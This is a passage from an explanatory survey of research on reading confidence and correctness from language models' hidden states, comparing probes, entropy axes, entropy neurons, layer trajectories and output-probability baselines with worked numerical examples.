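| Pythia 12B | about 19% | about 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 15–20% | about 80% |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite | 14.1% | 39.1% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that limiting prompts to one subject brings out the same kind of entropy axis as in their small models. The variance does become more concentrated in most of these models, but the link with entropy does not become stronger. They report the rank correlation between entropy and position on the first component for three models. When the prompts were all mathematical, its absolute value (the sign is arbitrary here) fell from 0.32 to 0.14 in Pythia 410M, from 0.34 to 0.16 in Phi-2, and from 0.59 to 0.51 in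 Llama. The main axis of variation on mathematics prompts may therefore mostly reflect something other than entropy.

The choice of prompts alone could produce much of the concentration. Suppose that, across mixed prompts, the variance is 4 along an entropy axis and 16 along directions related to topic and wording, so the entropy axis accounts for 20% of the total. If restricting the prompts to one subject reduces the other variance from 16 to 4, the entropy axis accounts for 50%, even though the variance along it is still 4. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their single-subject prompts also have a narrower range of words and syntax, and they suggest matching word frequencies in future tests.

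Their sampling method is less of a concern. They sorted 1,000 candidate prompts by entropy, divided them into five equal groups, and drew 15 from each. Since the groups are the same size, the sample should have roughly the same spread of entropies as the candidates, but this doesn't show how well the candidates represent ordinary use. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. In its main table, the first component of Pythia 410M accounts for 80% of the variance on mixed prompts, while a later passage gives 12% to 25%.

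Another experiment varied the evidence directly by putting up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", in each prompt before a new word to classify. A simple probability model supplies an exact posterior for this task. Position on the first component had a rank correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80 with the posterior's entropy in four language models, but only 0.03 in DeepSeek V2 Lite, which uses a different form of attention.

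Adding examples also lengthens the prompt, which could by itself move the vectors. However, the movement largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels, which doesn't change the length. Shuffling should also leave the posterior unchanged, because the paper's formula for it depends on how many labels are positive, not on which words they go with. The models seem to have responded to whether the labels fitted the words, which the formula ignores. Removing the axis from Pythia 410M barely affected its performance on this task, so the axis may be a by-product of how the model handles uncertainty.

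### Correctness is a different target

An entropy axis would not necessarily separate right answers from wrong ones. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, a near-certain "Sydney" and an equally certain "Canberra" have the same next-token entropy, so they belong at the same place on an entropy axis but at opposite ends of a correctness axis.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the dimensions that distinguish correct from incorrect answers. They gave each model questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each followed by a prewritten correct or incorrect answer. Their probes read the residual stream at the last token of the answer. Logistic regression had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Token entropy was close to guessing, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.52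 on the four models for which they report it.

They used partial least squares (PLS) to see how many dimensions the signal needs. Its first direction is the one along which hidden states covary most with the labels. For two classes, it runs from the average state for wrong answers to the average state for correct ones, as in a difference-of-means probe. Each later direction captures label-related variation that the earlier ones missed. The table shows the probe's AUROC for different numbers of these directions.

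| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.810 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

Every model peaked at between 2 and 8 dimensions, but correctness does not necessarily have that many separate components, because a probe can need extra PLS directions just to remove variation unrelated to correctness. In the earlier example with six marked answers, the first PLS direction would be (1, 0), which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the second removes the unrelated variation by letting the probe score answers along (1, −1), a single direction that ranks all six perfectly.

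Cho and colleagues interpret the decline beyond the peak as a sign that further directions add only noise. Adding directions gives the probe more ways to overfit, but some of those directions probably contain useful information. They describe their main logistic probes as reading the whole hidden state with a penalty on large weights. In nine of the 11 models, these probes scored higher than the best result from this comparison. For GPT-2, the main probe's AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.758 for the best result here.

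The hidden states vary in more dimensions than the probes need. Cho and colleagues estimated, without using labels, that the full set of hidden states has a dimension of 20 to 55 in early layers and 8 to 12 at the layer where probes worked best. That layer was the last in the GPT-2 models and roughly half to three-quarters of the way through the larger models. Features computed without labels, such as the length of the hidden state, reached AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.62. The low-dimensional subspace for correctness therefore isn't simply where the hidden states vary most.

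### Two averages are almost enough

Within these few dimensions, Cho and colleagues could replace the trained probe with two averages, μ_c for correct answers and μ_i for incorrect ones. A new hidden state x receives the confidence

conf(x) = exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) / [exp(−‖x − μ_c‖) + exp(−‖x − μ_i‖)]

where ‖x − μ‖ is the straight-line distance from x to an average. This equals σ(‖x − μ_i‖ − ‖x − μ_c‖), using the same σ as in logistic regression.

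Suppose the correct average μ_c is (0, 0) and the incorrect average μ_i is (4, 0). A hidden state at (0, 3) is 3 from μ_c and 5 from μ_i, so its confidence is σ(5 − 3) = σ(2), or 0.88. A state at (0, 0) is 0 from μ_c and 4 from μ_i, so its confidence is σ(4), or 0.98. A difference-of-means probe would give both states the same score because it would ignore the second entry. Both methods give 0.5 to any state equally far from the two averages, such as (2, 3). The scale is arbitrary, as it is for the difference-of-means probe, so the scores need rescaling.

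With eight PLS dimensions, this rule came within about 0.02 of logistic regression's AUROC in nine models. More complicated rules gained little. For Qwen2 7B, allowing the two groups to have differently shaped clouds raised AUROC from 0.913 to 0.921, and using two averages per group lowered it to 0.886. Correct and incorrect answers seem to form two broad clouds that differ mainly in where they are centred. Without PLS, distances between the full hidden states still gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91.

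Averages also need relatively few labels. For GPT-2, the rule had an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Guessing gives 0.5, so 25 examples provide about 70% of the improvement over guessing that is available with all the data. This is a fairer measure than the one Cho and colleagues use, which is that 25 examples give 90% of the full-data AUROC. For Qwen2 7B, averages and logistic regression were almost equal with up to 100 examples, and averages did slightly better with 400 (0.907 compared with 0.894).

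These results mostly concern answers the model reads rather than generates. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the two-average rule scored 0.957 when Qwen2 7B was given the answers but 0.688 when it produced them. Telling a true answer from a false one may be easier than telling the model's own correct answers from its mistakes. The low-dimensional structure is clearest for the first task. It also depends on the dataset, since a direction found on one set of questions often works poorly on another.

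The entropy axis and the correctness subspace come from different places in the network. Agarwal and colleagues mainly examined last-layer value vectors at the end of a prompt, whereas Cho and colleagues usually examined middle-layer hidden states at the end of an answer. Neither group measured how the two are related within one model. They could overlap on ordinary questions, where uncertain answers are more often wrong, but diverge on misconceptions.

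### Why the axes of a subspace have no names

It is tempting to assign a meaning to each dimension of such a subspace, for example missing knowledge to the first and ambiguity to the second. The regression gives no grounds for this. Suppose two coordinates a and b yield the score

3a + b

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (b − a)/√2. The same score becomes

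2.83a′ − 1.41b′

The rotation changes the second coordinate's weight from positive to negative, but every answer keeps its score. Distances between points also stay the same, so the two-average rule gives the same results. The data support the plane and the scores, but not any particular pair of axes within the plane. PLS puts its directions in a definite order, but that order comes from the procedure and needn't match any division in the model's computation.

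Cho and colleagues counted 2 to 8 dimensions, which is in the same range as the number of confidence mechanisms other researchers have found, but they treat the resemblance as a coincidence. They also looked for meaningful units with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only some of which are active at a time. No single feature explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, though the available autoencoder was for layer 6 of GPT-2 and the best probe was at the last layer.

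Researchers need more evidence than good predictions to say what an axis represents. Braun and colleagues, for instance, compared prompts that differed only in whether a reference was ambiguous. Researchers can also edit the axis and observe what changes. Sometimes they can tell what a component does from its weights.

### Neurons that change confidence without choosing an answer

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes entropy neurons, which are found near the end of the model. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. For entropy neurons, this vector lies almost entirely in the output matrix's null space, the directions that the matrix maps to zero, so they have almost no direct effect on any logit.

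They still affect the output because the model normalises the final hidden state before applying the output matrix. In a simplified version of this step, the model divides the hidden state by its length. Suppose the part that affects the logits has a length of 3 and there is nothing else, and the resulting logits are 2, 1 and 0 for "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". An entropy neuron now adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, so normalisation shrinks the original part to three-fifths of its previous size:

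| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Probabilities before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| Logits after | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Probabilities after | 0.541 | 0.297 | 0.163 | 0.99 |

The order of the answers stays the same, but the distribution is flatter, as if all the logits had been divided by a temperature of 1.67. A probe could detect the neuron's activity in the hidden state even though the added vector does not favour any answer.

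Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. When the model is less certain, its predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies, much as someone with no better information might guess a common word. Both types of neuron adjust how spread out the prediction is, and can do so without information about whether the leading answer is true.

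Later layers may also change how well calibrated the model is. According to *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), Joshi and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens on multiple-choice questions to compute the answer probabilities implied by each layer, and found a phase in the late layers that corrects the model's calibration. Cho and colleagues add that this research identified a low-dimensional calibration direction in the residual stream. Calibration can improve without changing how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so this direction may not show whether an answer is correct.

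### The path through the layers

A hidden state at one layer doesn't show how the model arrived there. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, looked for signs of error in the route. At the last token of the prompt, they recorded the vector m_ℓ that each layer's feed-forward network adds to the residual stream and computed the running sum

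s_ℓ = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_ℓ

Two paths can end at the same point but differ along the way. For example, the updates (2, 0) and (2, 0) lead to (4, 0), as do (2, 3) and (2, −3). The first path is straight and has a length of 4. The second has a length of 7.2, so its net movement is only 55% of the distance it covers. This ratio, called cumulative coherence, is one of eleven features that Eusebi and colleagues calculate at every layer. Others measure the size of an update relative to the average, whether it reinforces or opposes the running sum, and how closely it points towards the endpoint. Two of the eleven are numerically identical, so there are effectively ten. The path leaves out the attention heads' contributions.

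A logistic regression then predicts errors from these features, used alone and multiplied by the probability of the model's top answer. Its penalty sets many of the weights to zero. Eusebi and colleagues tested it on nine models and five sets of four-option questions. They measured the average error rate among the answers kept as the system withheld more of the doubtful ones. Withholding answers based on the path-based probe gave a lower error rate than withholding them based on the top answer's probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset, and in 35 when the probe didn't use that probability as an input. A larger network trained on the full hidden states was often better still, particularly on HaluSum, which asks about summaries of documents. On HaluSum with Llama 3.1 8B, the average error rates were 42% for the top answer's probability, 21% for the path-based probe and 13%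 for the larger network.

A model's internals can differ between a right and a wrong answer even when it gives both a similar probability. Qwen2.5 14B gave two of its MMLU answers a probability of about 0.97, but only one was right. In the first 30% of the layers, the running sum for the wrong answer already pointed unusually strongly in its final direction, while the running sum for the right answer did not.

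Early commitment does not always predict error. For the same model on HaluSum, closer alignment with the endpoint, measured just past the middle of the network, predicted a correct answer, and the main warning signs were large updates in the last quarter of the layers. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the strongest sign of error was movement around the middle of the network at right angles to the final direction. The features are related to one another, so the weight on any one depends partly on which others the probe includes, as with the entries of a hidden state. Eusebi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each model and dataset, and used only multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer depends on a single token.

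## Do the internals say more than the model's own output probabilities?

Probes often rank answers better than output scores do. The output used for comparison can be the words a model writes, the probability of its answer, or the logits of every token in the vocabulary. A probe can do better than one of these without doing better than the others, so how much information appears to be present in the internals but missing from the output depends on which one is used.

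### The claim that models know more than they show

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) trained linear probes to predict whether four models' free-form answers to questions were correct. The probes worked best at the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares the probes' AUROCs with those of the best of six output scores on each dataset. The six scores include versions of P(True) and the lowest logit among the answer's tokens.

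| Model | Dataset | Best output score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA (facts) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | WinoBias (pronouns) | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | Math | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA (facts) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | WinoBias (pronouns) | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | Math | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probe's lead ranges from 0.04 to 0.33 and is largest on WinoBias, which tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The probe was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of question, while the output scores require no training, so part of its lead may come from learning which sentences tend to mislead the model. On tasks they weren't trained on, the probes rarely beat the best logit score.

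Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, and they concluded that a model can encode the right answer while generating a wrong one. However, some of these groups favour the probe. In one, at least half of the samples for each question give the same wrong answer, so a majority vote is wrong by definition.

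Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the claim into something measurable. For each question, they pair every correct candidate answer with every incorrect one and compute

K = share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score

For a given question, K is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internals has a higher average K than every score computed from its token probabilities. For example, one question asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, such as "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The probability of generating each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. P(True), the probability the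 model gives to an answer being correct when asked to judge it, ranked five correctly, and a linear probe ranked all eight correctly.

The full test used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Averaged over three models, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output score, which was always P(True). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. These percentages are relative, so a K of 0.70 would be 40% higher than a K of 0.50.

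On 7.2% of questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and assigned the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. The probe can't have done this just by detecting which answers the model was likely to give. Its correct training examples were the model's own most probable answers, but if it had learned only to favor probable answers, it would have ranked the reference answer low.

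The practical gain was small. Using the probe to choose among the samples gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable sample and 21.2% for ordinary generation.

K compares only answers to the same question, so a model's general tendency to say "True" can't explain the gap. But K counts ties as failures, where AUROC would give half a point. This penalises a score that often saturates, such as P(True), which gave the correct answer "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same 0.980. The probe was also trained on labelled data from the same four kinds of question. The definition refers to every possible output score, but Gekhman and colleagues tested three, none of them trained.

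### From hidden state to margin to answer

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for where information is lost between the hidden states and the answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B (600 million parameters) 1,200 logic problems. Each problem lists premises and a conclusion, and the model must answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. Half of the conclusions are valid, and the others differ from a valid one by a single edit, usually a negation.

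Villuri and colleagues asked a model 1,200 times whether a conclusion was valid, using problems built from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. The model always answered YES, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on layer 18 still distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on structures it hadn't trained on. The logit margin between YES and NO, which requires no training, had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of the information the probe found was already in the output, although it never changed the model's answer.

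If the model has to choose between the two words, the last steps are

final hidden state h → margin m = u·h → YES if m > 0, otherwise NO

Here h is the hidden state after normalisation, and u is the output matrix's row for YES minus its row for NO. The margin u·h depends only on h, and the answer depends only on the margin, so each step can discard information but not add any. With u = (1, 1), for example, the hidden states (1, 3) and (3, 1) both give a margin of 4, so the margin alone can't distinguish them. Margins of 4 and 0.1 both give YES, so the answer alone can't distinguish those. Someone could therefore predict at least as much from the margin as from the answer, and at least as much from the hidden state as from the margin.

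This guarantee covers only the best possible predictor at each step from the final hidden state onward, so it doesn't apply to a linear probe on layer 18. Such a probe might miss information that isn't arranged linearly, and later layers can bring in more from other tokens. The probe could have done worse than the margin, so its lead of 0.076 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.096) is an experimental finding.

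### A threshold in the wrong place

A margin can rank conclusions well and still produce the same answer every time. Here are six invented margins:

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3.9 | YES | YES |
| 2 | yes | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| 3 | no | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| 4 | yes | 2.9 | YES | YES |
| 5 | no | 2.5 | YES | NO |
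| 6 | no | 1.9 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. But every margin is above the threshold of zero, so every answer is YES and half are wrong. The margins average 2.9, with a standard deviation of 0.63, so the average is about 4.7 standard deviations above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 2.7 makes five of the six answers correct without changing the ranking.

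Qwen3-0.6B's margins had the same problem. They were all positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues chose a new threshold, about 2.93, using 29 of the logical structures, and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for each structure, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin did just as well, but this requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

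The right threshold depends on the wording of the prompt. A threshold chosen for one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on another phrasing with a similar offset, but 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by about two standard deviations. An older method, which estimates the offset by putting a meaningless placeholder in the prompt, reached only 55.9% accuracy.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples also changed the order of the margins somewhat, as the rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins achieved.

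Villuri and colleagues then tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. Across the 90 combinations whose answer words had an ordinary meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A large enough offset forces accuracy towards 50% by arithmetic, so the margin's AUROC is more informative. It varied two to eight times less than accuracy within each model, which suggests that changing the prompt mostly moved the threshold rather than the ranking.

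### The gap narrows in larger models

The results for three sizes of Qwen3 were:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The larger models have no serious threshold problem, so fitting a new threshold adds almost nothing to forced-choice accuracy. The 8B model was less accurate in free replies because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO and were counted as wrong. Its margins on the same problems were still informative, so judging the model by its text alone would underestimate it.

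The probe's lead over the margin shrinks to about 0.01 in both larger models, with confidence intervals that barely exclude zero. The probe corrects some of the model's errors but introduces others. It correctly answered 52 (63%) of the 82 problems that the 4B model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was 95.0%, only about 22 problems better than the model's, so it must have missed about 30 that the model got right.

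### Wrong threshold, wrong direction or nothing there

When a model's answers carry no information about what is correct, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three possible reasons:

| Diagnosis | Margin's AUROC | Probe's AUROC | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | high | high | move the threshold |
| Wrong direction | near 0.5 | high | read the hidden state |
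| Nothing there | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | none by linear readout |

When the direction is wrong, the hidden state contains the information, but u, the direction the output matrix uses to compare YES with NO, doesn't capture it. "Nothing there" means only that a linear probe finds nothing, and a more flexible readout might still find something. Qwen3-0.6B fails on the logic problems mainly because its threshold is wrong, though its direction is also slightly off. The gap between valid and invalid conclusions, relative to their spread, was 75% as large along u as along the probe's direction. In the 4B model, the two directions separated the conclusions equally well.

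The table doesn't cover every failure. With arbitrary answer labels, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one option order, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The margin still contains the information, but changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking.

The logic problems have a weakness as a test of hidden knowledge, because an invalid conclusion may sound less plausible than a valid one. A probe on the model's hidden states still had an AUROC of 0.817 without the premises and 0.828 with the premises of a different problem, so much of its success didn't depend on whether the conclusion followed. But when the invalid conclusions kept the same words and swapped the roles of two things, the probe's AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

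Villuri and colleagues wrote maze problems to remove plausibility altogether. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes several moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model is asked whether the ant ends at a given position. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another problem of the same length, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

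The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had 0.587 and the probe 0.704, the probe's largest lead in the study. This suggests that hidden states are most useful when a model has worked out part of an answer but its output barely reflects it. On this task, a 1.7B model had a margin AUROC of 0.799, and moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

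### When the wording gives the answer away

In most probing studies, models write their own answers, and the text itself can reveal which answers are wrong. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions to the logic problems and compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, including length, format and completeness. They tested both on problems unlike the training problems.

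| How the answers were marked | Ten visible features | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two AI judges, strict (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two AI judges, lenient (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The visible features matched or beat the probes, and combining them with hidden states added nothing, because these small models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which can be spotted without looking inside the model. Braun and colleagues found that length alone is also a strong predictor in long reasoning.

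The marking method also affected the results. Scoring by keyword overlap marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, but the strict judges accepted only 5.5%. Keyword overlap partly measures the form of an answer, so a probe can predict these marks by detecting form. Testing on new problems doesn't reveal this, because form and marks are linked there too. On new problems, a classifier using four measures of the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises, beat every probe even before the model wrote anything.

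A probe's success in free generation isn't evidence of hidden knowledge until someone has tested how well the visible text alone predicts the same thing. Hidden states could still be informative in that setting despite these results, and a surface classifier would have fewer cues if the model always wrote complete, fluent answers.

### Common misconceptions are the main exception

In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, the internals have a large advantage on one kind of question. They compared P(True) with their two-average rule, which scores an answer by whether its hidden state is closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2 7B:

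| Dataset | P(True) | Two-average rule |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

On the three ordinary datasets, the two methods perform similarly, with P(True) slightly ahead on one. P(True) works well there, so its failure on TruthfulQA is unlikely to be due to a faulty implementation. In a separate comparison in the same paper, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.64 for this model on TruthfulQA, so its exact performance is uncertain, but a trained probe reached 0.94. Across the four models in that comparison, P(True) ranged from 0.44 to 0.64, semantic entropy from 0.55 to 0.60, and probes from 0.80 to 0.94. Semantic entropy is at a disadvantage in this test because the answers are prewritten rather than generated by the model.

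A misplaced threshold can't explain these results, because it doesn't affect AUROC. Cho and colleagues argue that the model assigns high confidence to the misconception, so its output reflects that confidence regardless of whether the answer is correct. This looks like what Villuri and colleagues call a wrong direction.

However, the probe may be recognising popular myths rather than detecting falsehood. It was trained on TruthfulQA answers marked correct or incorrect, and the two kinds could differ in how they sound. "Cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis" sounds like folk wisdom, while the correct answer is likely to sound cautious. Cho and colleagues ruled out simpler explanations. A probe that used only the answer's length had an AUROC of 0.54, and their probe still reached 0.926 on reworded answers it hadn't seen. But the probe could still recognise a myth after rewording. Villuri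 and colleagues included a classifier trained on the output of a separate text encoder among their controls, and that control would test this explanation more directly.

The method of Burns and colleagues, which learns without correctness labels, reached 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.80 on Qwen2 7B, so beating the output scores here doesn't require labels. But that method, too, could be detecting whether an answer sounds like a myth.

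### What a reader of text alone cannot check

If the text hides what the token probabilities show, users who see only text are at a disadvantage. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, make a formal case for this. Their first theorem considers the question of what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In one possible world the study exists, and an honest system should report its conclusion. In another it doesn't, and the system should decline to answer. A model that receives only the question gives each response the same probability in both worlds. If honesty means giving the right response with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the two requirements together need

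(1 − ε) + (1 − ε) ≤ 1

which is impossible when ε is less than one half.

Mason and Anand's second theorem adds retrieved documents, so the model could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. It assumes that a supervisor sees only the text and that, in either world, checking a particular plausible answer would take more resources than the supervisor has. The supervisor then has the same information in both worlds and gives the same reward, so training can't teach the model to give that answer in one world and decline in the other. Mason and Anand proved the core steps in Lean, a computer proof checker. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the supervisor can't tell the two worlds apart, which is doubtful wherever a quick lookup could check the answer.

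The first theorem also applies to probes. If a frozen model receives the same question in both worlds, its hidden states and token probabilities are the same, so no readout can distinguish the worlds. Only outside information, such as a retrieved document, can do that. Readouts can still be useful in practice because a model's weights come from training on text about the actual world.

Mason and Anand asked four models 100 questions with known answers and 100 that have none, such as questions about invented people or future events. Average token entropy distinguished the two sets with an AUROC of 0.757. No single feature of the text exceeded 0.70, and the models' stated confidence was worse than guessing, at 0.28 to 0.36. If a user could check only 30% of the responses, choosing them by entropy gave a final accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 87.6% for choosing by length.

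Token entropy is an output score, so this experiment supports giving users access to token probabilities but provides no evidence about hidden states. It also tests whether a question has an answer, not whether the model's answer is right. Entropy was lower for invented citations than for real ones, because the models invented references more fluently than they recalled them. Honest refusals also have low entropy, as do confident correct answers. The paper also contradicts itself on how entropy behaves in general. According to one figure caption, plausible inventions have high entropy, while according to another, fabricated responses have lower entropy than answers to knowable questions.

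### Which baselines a probe has to beat

The output contains far more information than the YES–NO margin. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models images of simple objects and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered almost everything about each scene. Probes on just the "yes" and "no" logits mainly recovered things that affect the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. Probes on more of the top logits also recovered the sphere's size and material, which were not part of the question, and to some extent the properties of other objects.

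The full set of logits contains nearly all the information in the final hidden state. Qwen2.5-7B's output matrix turns the 3,584 numbers of the normalised hidden state into more than 150,000 logits, which determine that state completely except along any directions that the matrix maps to zero. A linear probe on all the logits can therefore reproduce any linear probe on the final hidden state that doesn't use those directions. Knowledge is hidden only when someone reads just part of the output, or when an earlier layer held information that the final layer lost.

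A claim that hidden states contain more than the output therefore has to beat several baselines, each of which tests a different explanation for the probe's success:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Logit margin or P(True), with a fitted threshold | The output has the information, but the cut-off is wrong |
| Classifier trained on the top logits with the same labels | The probe wins because it had training data |
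| Length and format of the answer, difficulty of the question | Wrong answers look different, or hard questions are easy to spot |
| Probe or text encoder that sees only the answer | Correct answers sound more plausible |

The fitted threshold matters only when the comparison uses accuracy. Researchers can also limit the comparison to answers with similar output confidence, which shows what a probe adds to the score the user already has.

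Villuri and colleagues' maze problems come closest to meeting these standards, and the probe's lead there was 0.118 on short paths. On the logic problems, its lead was 0.076 in the smallest model and about 0.01 in the two larger ones. Gekhman and colleagues found a much larger difference on obscure facts, as did Cho and colleagues on misconceptions, and a misplaced threshold can't explain either result. But both teams compared a trained readout of hidden states with untrained output scores. A classifier trained on the logits with the same labels would show how much of the advantage depends on access to the model's internals.

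## Does a readout trained on one task work on another?

Most of the results so far come from tests on the same kind of question as the training data. In use, inputs may differ from that data in three ways. They may be new questions of a familiar kind, such as trivia questions outside the training set. They may belong to a new task, such as arithmetic for a probe trained on trivia. Or the task may stay the same while the text changes, as when people write in another language or make typing errors. Probes usually keep working on new questions of a familiar kind, often fail on new tasks, and do better in new languages than one might expect.

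### The ranking survives but the threshold moves

A change of task can ruin a probe's calibration without affecting its ranking. Suppose the hidden states on a new task differ from the old ones in a way that adds 3 to every sum w·h + b:

| Correct? | Old task: sum | Score | New task: sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.99 |
| yes | 1 | 0.73 | 4 | 0.98 |
| no | 0.5 | 0.62 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
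| yes | −0.5 | 0.38 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| no | −1 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.88 |
| no | −2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.73 |

The AUROC is 0.89 on both tasks because the scores rank correct and wrong answers in the same order. On the old task the scores average 0.50, which matches the share of correct answers. On the new task they average 0.91, although half the answers are still wrong, and a cut-off of 0.5 accepts all six answers. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 restores the old decisions.

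Finding the new cut-off normally requires marked answers from the new task. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) avoided this by training probes on four datasets, testing them on a fifth, and moving the cut-off until the share of positive classifications matched the training data. This works in the example above only because half the answers are correct on each task.

### Features that accompany truth

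Early critics questioned what probes learn. Azaria and Mitchell had gotten good results when they tested their true-or-false classifiers on topics outside the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the procedure with LLaMA 30B and also did well, with 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. They then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

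Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. Familiarity would fit the results, because "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" often occur together, and a probe that measures familiarity would therefore rate both the true sentence and its negation as true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports a similar reversal in early layers, where probes trained on simple statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, and finds that the reversal disappears in the middle layers. But depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers.

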